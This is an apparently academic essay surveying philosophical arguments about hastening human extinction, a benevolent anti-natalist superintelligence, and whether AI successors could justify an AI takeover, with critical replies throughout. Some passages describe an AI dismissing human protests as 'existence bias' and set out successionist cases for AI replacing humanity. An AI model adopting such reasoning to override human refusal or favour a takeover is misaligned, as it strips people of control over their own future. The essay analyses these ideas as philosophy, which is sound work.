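Even people who expect the future to be good might think it too risky. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that someone who accepts the total view but dislikes risk should prefer to hasten the end of humanity. He starts with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who values every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

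The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility. It uses a function, r, to adjust the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted value is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst).

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might instead use r(p) = p². Sheila's 50% chance then has a weight of 0.25, so the risky reserve is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, well below 49.

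We can treat humanity's survival as a gamble of the same kind. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give an example in which a planet has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40, so a risk-neutral person should choose it. But for a risk-averse person with r(p) = p², the value of survival is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is slightly better.

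Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures, measuring value in years of extraordinarily happy human life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | One in a million | 10^19 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | Nearly all the rest | 10^13 |
| Extinction within a century | One in a thousand | 10^6 |
| Long and miserable | One in a billion | −10^19 |

He then imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long happy future, but helping humanity last also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end for humanity. On the ordinary expected-value calculation, we should support the Happy Future Fund. But Pettigrew calculates that someone cautious enough to prefer 35 new birds for certain to Sheila's gamble on 100 should support the Quiet End Foundation.

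This is surprising, since the happy future is a thousand times more likely than the miserable one. It happens because caution reduces the weight given to small chances of the best outcome and increases the weight given to small chances of the worst. With r(p) = p², the happy future's weight falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, while the miserable future's weight rises from one in a billion to about two in a billion.

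Much also depends on Pettigrew's assumption that a donation to the Quiet End Foundation reduces the probability of each of the other three futures by the same amount, two in ten billion. This removes a fifth of the chance of misery but only a negligible fraction of the chance of a mediocre future. If the donation instead reduced all three probabilities in proportion, as it would if a quiet end were equally likely to prevent whichever future was coming, the calculation would favour survival even with r(p) = p². Mogensen reports a version of the model in which the miserable future is a hundred times more likely and the mediocre one is worth a hundredth as much. In that version even moderate caution favours extinction outright, though nobody has good evidence for the numbers in either version.

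Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should be cautious on behalf of those who do. Suppose eight climbers are roped together, and their leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to the more cautious people our choices affect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is that she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that our choices affect which future people exist, and so how cautious future people are. If a couple could have either a child who would hate risk or one who would love it, they can't decide which to have by considering "the" child's attitude to risk.

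A simpler objection to the whole argument is that we can reduce the risk of misery without ending humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. However cautious we are, it is better to replace some of the chance of a miserable future with a chance of a happy or mediocre one than with a chance of extinction. They also doubt that everyone would ever agree to stop having children, so hastening extinction would probably mean something like war or a reckless race to build advanced AI. A war could leave survivors in a worse world, and an AI might disempower people permanently instead of killing them.

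Mogensen questions whether extinction is the cautious choice. If an AI replaced us, its values would be harder to predict than ours, so a cautious person might prefer that humanity survive, despite its faults.

He also points out that, on Buchak's theory, our choices depend on what we believe about the rest of the universe. Suppose a cautious person with r(p) = p² can add 2 units of wellbeing for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. Taken alone, the certain option is better, at 2 against 1.75. But suppose the universe already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. If we include those units in the calculation, the gamble is better, at 5.57 against 5.4. The total is now uncertain under either option, so avoiding the extra risk matters less. If there may be vast amounts of happiness or misery on other planets, even a very cautious person could therefore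 prefer human survival. But some people will think it counts against a theory if it makes our reasons to survive depend on the wellbeing of aliens.

In the published version of *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew says that many people will take his result to refute the assumptions behind it, and that he remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

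### A benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that reaches the pro-extinctionist conclusion on its own. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, describes it as an AI built to help us with ethical deliberation, which may come to understand our values better than we do. In the German version of the essay (Metzinger 2017), the superintelligence makes minimising suffering its most important goal. It knows that no being can suffer from its own non-existence, concludes that non-existence is in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and decides to act benevolently.

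An AI could conclude that the end of humanity would be an improvement without hating humans or getting any facts wrong. The conclusion depends mostly on the priority the AI gives to suffering. People who never exist can't suffer, but they can't fall in love or hear music either. An AI that gave enough weight to love and music could start from the same facts and conclude that people should go on having children.

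The AI dismisses our protests as the result of an "existence bias", a craving for life that evolution has built into us and that stops us from seeing the truth. But evolution also gave us our horror of pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits our attachment to life, it should equally discredit our conviction that suffering is so terrible, which is the premise the AI started from.

A philosopher who becomes convinced of negative utilitarianism usually publishes a paper, which other philosophers can then criticize. If a superintelligence acted on the same theory, a mistake in the theory could end humanity before anyone had pointed it out. A developer might therefore give an AI a theory of value and add a rule against killing. But that rule wouldn't forbid a dying-extinction, which an AI could cause by making everyone infertile. Requiring consent as well would help, though consent might mean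 very little if the AI could persuade anyone of anything. It would be safer to build an AI that presented its arguments and left the decision to us, as long as it accepted a refusal rather than dismissing it as existence bias.

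## Whether AI successors could carry on what matters

An asteroid that ended all civilisation would leave nobody to be happy, make music or finish science, but a superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own. Several of the reasons for wanting humanity to continue are really reasons for wanting *somebody* to continue, so we need to ask whether they would be satisfied by AI successors (AI systems that would carry on a civilisation after humans had died out or lost control).

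Matthew Barnett uses this contrast in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where an unaligned AI is one that doesn't share human preferences. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For utilitarians who care about the long-term future, extinction is so bad mainly because it prevents an enormous amount of future wellbeing.
2. An asteroid that ended all civilisation would prevent nearly all of it.
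3. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation itself.
4. An impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human wellbeing to the same amount of AI wellbeing.
5. So an AI takeover prevents an enormous amount of wellbeing only if the AI civilisation would contain much less of it than a human one.

The usual argument for delaying AI is that even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a long wait, because so much future value is at stake. If Barnett is right, this argument needs a further premise about what an AI civilisation would be like. He suspects that many people instead rely on a preference for the human species, which he thinks is speciesist.

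Barnett thinks extinction by AI would be bad, mainly because everyone alive would die. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than what people already face, with billions dying of old age over several decades.

Someone could reject step 3, since an AI might take over and then destroy itself in a war with other AIs. Someone who accepts that step could still supply the missing premise in several ways. The AIs might not be conscious, or nothing might ever go well or badly for them. They might also pursue worthless goals, or create beings that suffer.

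### Would anyone be there?

One possible premise is that AI successors would probably not be conscious. If the superintelligence and all its copies feel nothing, they might compose symphonies, but nobody would enjoy them. If only pleasure and pain matter, their future is then worth the same as the empty one the asteroid leaves behind.

The premise has to be a little stronger than this, because people who kept control of AI might also fill the future with digital minds. Barnett expects the cost of producing conscious and unconscious AIs to mostly decide which kind is made, whether humans or AIs are in charge. Defenders of delay must therefore claim that a human-led future would contain more conscious beings than an AI-led one. It might, if only because it would include people, and they might care whether their machines felt anything.

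Researchers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. *Computational functionalism* holds that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its parts at once, and a computer could do the same. Barnett thinks very sophisticated AIs would quite probably be conscious on theories like this. He adds that octopuses and humans are widely thought to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in each line, it is probably not a rare accident.

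But octopuses and humans are both alive, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path of development, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. This is a reason to doubt that the first AI to take over would be conscious, but a weaker reason to doubt that its successors would be, since a superintelligence with millions of years to work could build machines very unlike today's.

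It is hard to tell from an AI system's behavior whether it feels anything. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports early evidence that AI models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but no conclusive proof that they feel either. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed testing whether a machine is conscious by asking whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think an advanced language model could easily pass unless its training had been restricted. People have written a great deal about souls and reincarnation, and a model trained on their writing could repeat it without feeling anything.

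A conscious being might still have no wellbeing. We can imagine a machine that sees colours and hears sounds but takes no pleasure in them and wants nothing. Nothing could be good or bad for it, so a galaxy full of such machines would contain no more wellbeing than an empty one.

On preference theories of wellbeing, our lives go well when we get what we want. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that we can attribute preferences to an AI without settling whether it is conscious. One of their examples is a mind that prefers there to be at least fourteen stars. It would get what it wants for a very long time, but it is hard to believe that a trillion such minds could make up for the loss of humanity. Some preference theorists would exclude this case by requiring that a mind endorse its preferences or feel joy when it satisfies them. Shulman and Bostrom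 think digital minds could probably meet these conditions too.

### What the AIs would want

The standard example of an AI with a worthless goal is one that turns the universe into paperclips. Many people who aren't worried about AI successors think a real AI would want something more interesting. They tend to compare AIs to our children, who also grow up to want different things than we do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. On that comparison, we might get an automated PepsiCo maximising its strange new equivalent of profit, rather than automated children making strange new art across the galaxies.

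Barnett replies that a goal can seem worthless and still satisfy whoever pursues it. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but the person may be very happy to get the watch. A civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers might enjoy its work too. He also doubts that real AIs would have such odd goals, because developers train them largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having.

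People also wouldn't use the universe as a utilitarian would like. Barnett points out that most of the conscious beings we deliberately create are animals we raise for food, and that we prefer to keep wild places natural even if this is bad for the animals in them. He expects people who controlled advanced AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. An AI civilisation therefore wouldn't have to be exceptionally altruistic to do as well as ours by utilitarian standards.

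These are good points against assuming that an AI future would be worthless, but they don't show that it would be about as good as a human one. As Barnett accepts, an AI can learn human ideas about what is valuable without valuing those things. Christiano adds that if we wouldn't be happy for an AI to get what it wants, we shouldn't hope for much value as a by-product. A paperclip factory might need some conscious workers, but it would have only as many as it needed to make paperclips, and nobody would be trying to make their lives go well.

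We may also want successors to carry on things other than wellbeing. Someone who cares about science might be glad if an AI finished our theory of physics, even if the AI felt nothing. But someone who values science because it gives people new understanding would want the scientist to be conscious. Someone who cares about friendship or justice will want the AIs to have these things, not just to enjoy making paperclips. On these views, replacing our civilisation with one devoted to making paperclips could be a great loss, even if every paperclip-maker were happier than any human.

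An AI future could also be worse than an empty one. Evolution seems to have given animals pain because it helps guide behaviour. If a superintelligence needed billions of workers, it might give them pain for the same reason, and it might have none of the sympathy that evolution gave us. Only conscious AIs could suffer, so someone who relies on this premise can argue for delay even if the AIs would certainly be conscious.

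But people who kept control of AI might also create digital minds that suffer. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which companies constantly delete old minds and replace them with newer versions that do more work on the same hardware. Each mind might be mature and capable of living for centuries, but exist for only a few days. If people cared only about humans, they might not try very hard to stop this. So the argument has to assume that AIs in charge would create *more* suffering than we would, and our treatment of farm animals gives some reason to doubt that.

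### Beings who gain more than we do

An AI future could be better than anything humans could achieve alone. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea resembles Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary creature that always gains more from our sacrifices than we lose. Nozick meant the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to such a creature.

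Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries:

| Path | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Digital minds could copy themselves as fast as hardware allowed |
| Cost of living | They could live well without food, housing or medicine |
| Speed | Thousands of years of experience could fit into one calendar year |
| More frequent pleasure | They needn't get bored, tired or hungry |
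| More intense pleasure | They might feel a bliss that human brains can't produce |
| Cheap preferences | They might want only things that are easy to provide |
| Strong preferences | They might want things more strongly than any human does |
| Other goods | They could have more knowledge, virtue, achievement or friendship |
| Size of mind | Minds much larger or smaller than ours might get more wellbeing from the same resources |

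These advantages could be very large. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, before we count any difference in speed or happiness.

The idea that AI successors might feel more intense pleasure than we do is more speculative, but Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary argument for it. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as strong as the worst pains.

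In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. One mind might gain more than any human could, or a great many minds might each gain an ordinary amount. The difference matters to contractualists, who would have to take a single ecstatic mind very seriously but need not give weight to the number of ordinary ones.

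Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian calculation says that we should give them everything and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise instead. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Super-beneficiaries | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to digital minds that benefit from resources far more than humans do, and C gives those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, C may also be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example,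 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything people own today. The paper recommends making A and B less likely in order to make C more likely, partly because we might be wrong about ethics and partly to avoid conflict.

AI Frontiers objects that Shulman and Bostrom's proposed split, with 0.01% of resources set aside for humans, leaves people in a "terrarium" while AIs get the cosmos. It adds that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. The objection has some force. If 10^58 digital people could one day live, the share set aside for humans could have supported 10^54 of them, so anyone who thinks we must maximise the number of happy lives has a reason to give that share to digital people instead. But Shulman and Bostrom propose the split partly because they don't think we should rely on a single moral theory.

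A deal to share wealth between humans and digital minds would be harder to keep than to make. Digital minds would soon vastly outnumber humans, and if each had one vote, they could change the tax system. An equal basic income for everyone would either become unaffordable or fall below what a human needs to live on. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, though they worry about whether it is right to design people to agree with us.

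The possibility of super-beneficiaries gives us little reason to worry less about an AI takeover. If people kept control, they could create super-beneficiaries on purpose and make sure their lives went well. An AI that seized control might create them too, but it might instead pursue something with no moral value, such as making paperclips.

### How much a takeover would lose

We can put these considerations together with some invented numbers. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100, an empty universe is worth 0, and people who kept control of AI would achieve 60. Let c be the probability that the AIs in an AI-led future are conscious, and s the value they would achieve if they were. If we assume that unconscious AIs achieve nothing of value, the expected value of the AI future is c × s, and the future value lost in a takeover is

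60 − (c × s).

| What the AI future is like | c | s | c × s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably unconscious | 10% | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Conscious but with mostly worthless goals | 70% | 10 | 7 | 53 |
| As good as ours, if conscious | 70% | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Better than ours, if conscious | 90% | 80 | 72 | −12 |
| Full of suffering, if conscious | 70% | −50 | −35 | 95 |

An asteroid that ended all civilisation would cause a loss of 60. If AIs are probably unconscious or have mostly worthless goals, a takeover is nearly as bad as the asteroid. If they would have better lives than ours, a takeover makes the far future better, and the only losses are to people now alive. If their lives would be full of suffering, a takeover is much worse than the asteroid. In that case the loss grows with the chance that AIs are conscious, and at a 10% chance it would be only 65.

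These losses affect how much risk is tolerable. Suppose building AI safely would add 10 to the value of the human future. Leaving aside the deaths of people now alive, the simple rule p < B / (B + L), where p is the chance of failure, B the gain from success and L the loss from failure, allows a risk of about 14% if failure would lose 60, but about 36% if it would lose only 18.

A loss of 18 is 30% of what people would have achieved. If we expected 500 trillion future people with equally good lives, it would be like losing 150 trillion of them, nearly 19,000 times the number now alive. So if the future matters as much as utilitarians usually think, Barnett has to show that AI and human futures are about equally good *in expectation*, counting the chance that the AIs feel nothing. It isn't enough to show that AIs would probably be conscious and that, if they were, they would do as well as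 us.

Barnett thinks AI successors may well be better than us, because they might get more wellbeing from the same resources or be more utilitarian. Using the numbers in the table, if AIs were equally likely to be as good as us if conscious or to be better, the expected loss would be only 3. Adding a 10% chance of the future full of suffering, and splitting the other 90% evenly, raises it to about 12. Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to rule out either figure, which counts against being sure that a takeover would destroy nearly everything of value, or that it wouldn't.

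### Stepping aside on purpose

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should bring about our own extinction so that artificial creatures can have the Earth's resources. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices, such as cruelty and arbitrary prejudice. These creatures could fall in love and write novels, and they wouldn't have to grow old.

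Shiller's main moral premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Most of us think we shouldn't ruin the climate for a small gain, even though our choice of policy affects who will be born. Shiller sees no good grounds for accepting a duty not to make the future worse while rejecting a similar reason to make it better. He concludes that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than human children and use fewer resources, the "good and decent thing" is to let them replace us.

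Shiller rules out force and suicide, so this isn't a defence of an AI takeover. He also allows that people may have a right to keep having human children. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and the last people would have each other and their artificial descendants for company.

Shiller considers several objections to replacing humans with artificial creatures. One is that our imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that we could give artificial creatures the right imperfections, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Another is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. A third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more diverse than we are, and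 that we could keep a few small human communities if diversity required it.

Someone who is neutral about adding happy people could still accept much of Shiller's argument, which gives it an advantage over the argument from lost lives. That part of it concerns who should make up the next generation, not how large the generation should be.

The weak point in Shiller's argument is the claim that we would lose little. He mainly counts harm to the wellbeing of people alive during the change. If humanity has final value, as Frick thinks, its end is a further loss, and on Cohen's view only a big enough improvement could justify that loss. Shiller thinks our attachment to humanity is understandable but not supported by any weighty reason. He also allows that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

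Lavazza and Vilaça think humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out, they think we should try to save part of that value by building successors. They imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, as in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, where a mother plans for a robot to replace her dying daughter. We would give each robot a person's memories as stories, pictures and sounds, but leave out antisocial tendencies.

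They accept that these robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way we are, but think an Earth with them would still have more value than one without. The robots might behave morally, even without moral feelings, and might one day restart life from chemicals and help conscious beings evolve again. The hope of restarting life seems a good reason to build them, just as a seed bank is worth having if the crops may die. It is less clear that their good behaviour has value in itself if it never benefits anyone.

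When extinction is certain, AI successors only have to be better than nothing, but in an AI takeover they have to be much better than nothing because they replace people who might otherwise have survived. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a rogue superintelligence could be a "super-successor", because humans made it and it would contain much of what we have been. But that doesn't mean it would carry on our lives in any way we would have wanted, just as a murderer doesn't carry on his victim's life by keeping the victim's diaries.

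Successors could also matter to people now alive. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. This would partly answer Scheffler's worry about a world without births. An astronomer in an infertile world might be glad to leave her observations to a robot, but a cancer researcher would still have no future human patients to help.

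### Which successors, and do we have a choice?

In 2018, Christiano guessed that the most important question in moral philosophy was which unaligned AIs would make good successors. He imagines simulating the Earth again and again until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. When the simulated beings are slightly less advanced than we are, we show them the real world and hand them control. They wouldn't be aligned with us in the sense of trying to do what we want, but we might still be happy for them to have the future.

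He would hand over control to a simulated civilisation only after we had tested whether its members were nice, meaning that they would do the same for another simulated civilisation if they were in our position. This is a version of the golden rule. If enough civilisations followed it, those that failed to align their own AI could still leave the world to someone decent. The test might be hard to carry out, because we would have to predict how aliens would treat other aliens in a situation we couldn't fully simulate. But it shows that a successor could deserve our trust because of how it would treat others, even if it didn't share our tastes.

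Daniel Faggella promotes the idea of a *worthy successor*, which Samuel describes in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give up control to it. An AI that took over by force would not qualify, because we would not have given up control willingly. But we might be willing only because the AI had talked us into it, so the definition would also have to require that we would still be willing if we knew the truth about what the AI felt and wanted.

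Others think the choice isn't really ours. AI Frontiers quotes the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Rich Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession". Asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be.

Sutton claims that succession by AI is inevitable and that it would be good, but these claims need separate arguments. Everyone now alive will die, but this doesn't make death good, and we still go to the doctor to delay it. Even if AI will eventually replace us, it might do so in ten years or ten thousand, and our successors might be joyful or feel nothing. If we can influence any of this, we have a reason to resist some kinds of succession. Succession might also be good even if it isn't inevitable. Shiller argues that we should choose to be replaced,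 which would make little sense if we had no choice.

Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, differ on this point too. AI Frontiers reports that Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, has estimated that about 5% of AI professionals think we should embrace extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% accept it because they think AI will be morally superior. These are one person's estimates, so the exact figures don't mean much. But fitness is a poor reason to welcome a successor, since a virus could outlast us without carrying on what matters.

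## Whether it is right to favour humanity over its successors

Suppose we learned that AI successors would be conscious, have friends, make discoveries, and live lives at least as good as ours. Many people would still rather humanity survived, and some successionists think this preference is just a prejudice.

### The charge of speciesism

One of them seems to be Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* by comparing it with racism. A racist gives less weight to people's interests because of their race, and a speciesist gives less weight to a being's interests because of its species. Applied to AI, the charge goes roughly like this:

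1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. Conscious, flourishing AIs would have interests like ours.
3. So it is a prejudice to prefer human survival to theirs merely because humans are human.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the premises show only that we shouldn't discount an AI's pain or happiness. Someone can think that Basque speakers and Spanish speakers matter equally and still be sorry if Basque died out.

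The charge of speciesism also doesn't apply to most of what people object to in an AI takeover, which is the killing. If one nation killed its neighbours and filled their land with its own, happier children, we would condemn it, though everyone involved was human. We should also condemn humans who killed a flourishing population of AIs to make room for themselves. An objection to killing that covers both humans and AIs isn't speciesist, so the charge applies only to any preference for humanity that remains once we set the killing aside.

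A preference for humans may have little to do with species. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suspects that most people accused of speciesism care about *persons*, meaning rational and self-aware beings, and would treat an intelligent alien much as they treat a human. If he is right, these people are not speciesists, but their concern for persons gives them no reason to favour humans over AIs that are also persons. They would have to justify that preference by something special about humanity or about our relationship to it.

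### The human standpoint

Bernard Williams thought our relationship to humanity was enough to justify favouring it. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but only because nothing is important to the universe. Things matter *to* someone, and when we ask how to live, we ask as human beings. He thinks "she's a human being" can be a reason to help someone without further argument. "He's white" isn't a reason of this kind, and even racists seldom treat it as one. They usually add false claims about intelligence or character.

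Williams imagines benevolent, far-sighted aliens who understand us well and conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some people might study the aliens' reasoning, find no mistake in it, and offer to help. Williams thinks the right question to ask these people is which side they are on.

This case closely resembles that of a wise superintelligence that wants to replace us. Williams is surely right that we needn't agree to our own removal as soon as we lose an argument. But people also ask "Which side are you on?" in wars, often to stop others from asking whether the war is just, and AIs could ask each other the same question. If humans may favour humans because they are human, AIs may presumably favour AIs. The argument then implies that each side should fight for itself when there is room for only one civilisation.

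Williams might accept that, since he doubts there is a neutral position from which to decide who should win. A bigger problem is that taking a human standpoint doesn't settle what we will care about. Shiller is human, yet he thinks we should let artificial creatures replace us. We can't call him a traitor without first showing that we owe humanity our loyalty.

### Partiality to our own kind

Family life suggests that partiality can be justified. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) describes a parent outside a burning building who can save either their own child or two strangers. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, saving the child seems to be a mistake, but very few parents could believe that. Utilitarians can answer that parents have instrumental reasons to care for their own children, for example that children do better when somebody is devoted to them. But Williams said of a similar case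 that a man who stops to work out whether morality lets him save his wife has had "one thought too many".

If favouring your own child isn't a prejudice, perhaps favouring humanity isn't either. But a parent and child share a life, whereas almost all human beings are strangers to each other. Fellow citizens are a better comparison, because most of them never meet but they share a history and institutions. Humans as a whole share less than that, though we have childhood, old age and a few thousand years of recorded history in common.

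Partiality also has limits. A father may spend his savings on an operation for his daughter even if the money could have saved several strangers, but he may not take a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, partiality might allow us to use the Earth's resources for human children rather than to create happier AIs, but it wouldn't allow us to kill or torment AIs that already exist.

### Eigenism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has turned partiality into a formula. He calls his theory Eigenism, from the German prefix *eigen*, meaning "own". A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, but an Eigenist first multiplies each being's wellbeing by its *connectedness* to whoever is judging:

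S_u = Σ c_u(i) × w(i).

Here u is the judge's *pattern*, meaning the memories, values, relationships and projects that make up an identity. The wellbeing of each being i is w(i), and c_u(i) is the share of the pattern that this being carries, from 0 to 1. The formula gives egoism if c_u(i) is 1 for the judge and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if it is the same for every sentient being.

Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern divide the credit for it. If only you and your sister remember a childhood holiday, each gets half the credit for that memory, whereas each speaker of English gets little credit for knowing English. Hendrycks takes this rule from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing credit among contributors to a joint result.

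Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI whose pleasures are thousands of times more intense than ours. He thinks a utilitarian must say yes if the AI's pleasure is greater than the joy people lose. Most of us would feel that the mayor had betrayed the city, and Hendrycks thinks this is because the AI has no part in the city's shared life.

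We can compare Eigenism with the total view by supposing that a million AIs could replace a community of 1,000 people. The AIs would be twice as happy, and because they learned from human writing, they would carry a tenth of the community's pattern.

| | 1,000 people stay | A million AIs replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of each | 10 | 20 |
| Total wellbeing | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Share of the pattern carried | 100% | 10% |
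| Connected wellbeing | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

On the total view, replacement is 2,000 times as good. On Eigenism it is a fifth as good, and even a trillion AIs would not make it better, because they would divide the same tenth of the pattern into smaller shares. Eigenism therefore rejects the argument that enough contented AIs could make up for the loss of humanity.

But the formula would still favour replacing humanity with AIs if each AI had a wellbeing above 100, which super-beneficiaries might easily exceed. Hendrycks avoids this result in the Chicago case by assuming that the AI has no connection to the city at all, which is unlikely if developers trained it on human writing.

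### Would an Eigenist care about distant people?

Eigenism is also a poor defence of humanity if it gives very little weight to most humans. Hendrycks estimates, as an illustration, how a typical person's concern would be distributed:

| Who | Share of total concern |
|---|---|
| Yourself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| A close AI companion, if conscious | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |
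| Family dog | 0.0038 |

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* noticed that the dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all the foreign strangers combined. According to the blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, you would count for about 360 billion times as much as one such stranger. The figures above give a ratio of more than 900 billion. Taken literally, that ratio means five more months of good life for you would outweigh forty lost years for each of those strangers.

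Hendrycks says the estimates are only illustrative. He adds that strangers together count for about as much as extended family, so it can be rational to support a policy that is inconvenient for you but greatly helps millions of people. He also thinks we have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because we all benefit from living in a society that condemns cruelty. But this implies that killing foreigners is wrong largely because of what it does to the rest of us. It would also give little protection in the case of extinction, since nobody would be left to condemn the killer.

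Eigenism gives some weight to anyone who shares any of your pattern, so it doesn't permit complete indifference to distant humans. But it gives them so little weight that an Eigenist with something to gain from AI might take appalling risks with other people's lives.

The blog post also makes the more basic objection that we should help our families for their own sake, not because they are, in a sense, partly us. If a stranger's child were more like you than your own child is, Eigenism would seem to favour the stranger's. This example is slightly unfair, since Hendrycks counts shared history as well as resemblance. But a parent who has raised a child very unlike them still doesn't love that child as an extension of themselves. A further objection is that, under Eigenism, killing everyone on Earth would hardly matter if an exact copy of the Earth existed elsewhere in the universe, because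 our pattern would survive there.

Connectedness doesn't always favour humans, either. The AI companion in the table counts for fourteen times as much as all foreign strangers together. Hendrycks welcomes such close ties because he hopes AIs will share so much history with particular people that harming those people would mean harming part of themselves. But an AI successor that had lived among us for decades might be closer to us than most humans are. Hendrycks also thinks connectedness fades as information is lost over time, so an Eigenist has strong reasons to protect our grandchildren but little reason to mind whether people or AIs are living here in a million years.

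### What final value can defend

Frick's view that humanity has final value avoids these difficulties. It doesn't require us to give a human's pain more weight than an AI's, or to care about people only if they are like us. It also allows AI successors to have final value of their own, just as someone who wants to save the Basque language can admire Spanish.

Cohen thought a big enough improvement could justify losing a valuable thing, and AI successors might be a very big improvement. Humanity could also survive on very little. If ten million people kept a large, well-protected territory, with their languages, universities and memories, while AIs had the rest of the galaxy, much of what Frick wants to preserve would still be there. Humanity's final value is therefore a good reason to object to extinction, but it doesn't show that humans should own or govern most of the future.

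### Judging by the values we hold

Some people defend a preference for humanity by pointing out that we can judge a future only by our own values. If AIs cared about nothing we care about, their future would be bad by those values.

This is true, but a committed utilitarian also judges by her own values, and by those values an AI's happiness is as good as ours. The defence is an account of where our standards come from, and it does not show that they favour humans.

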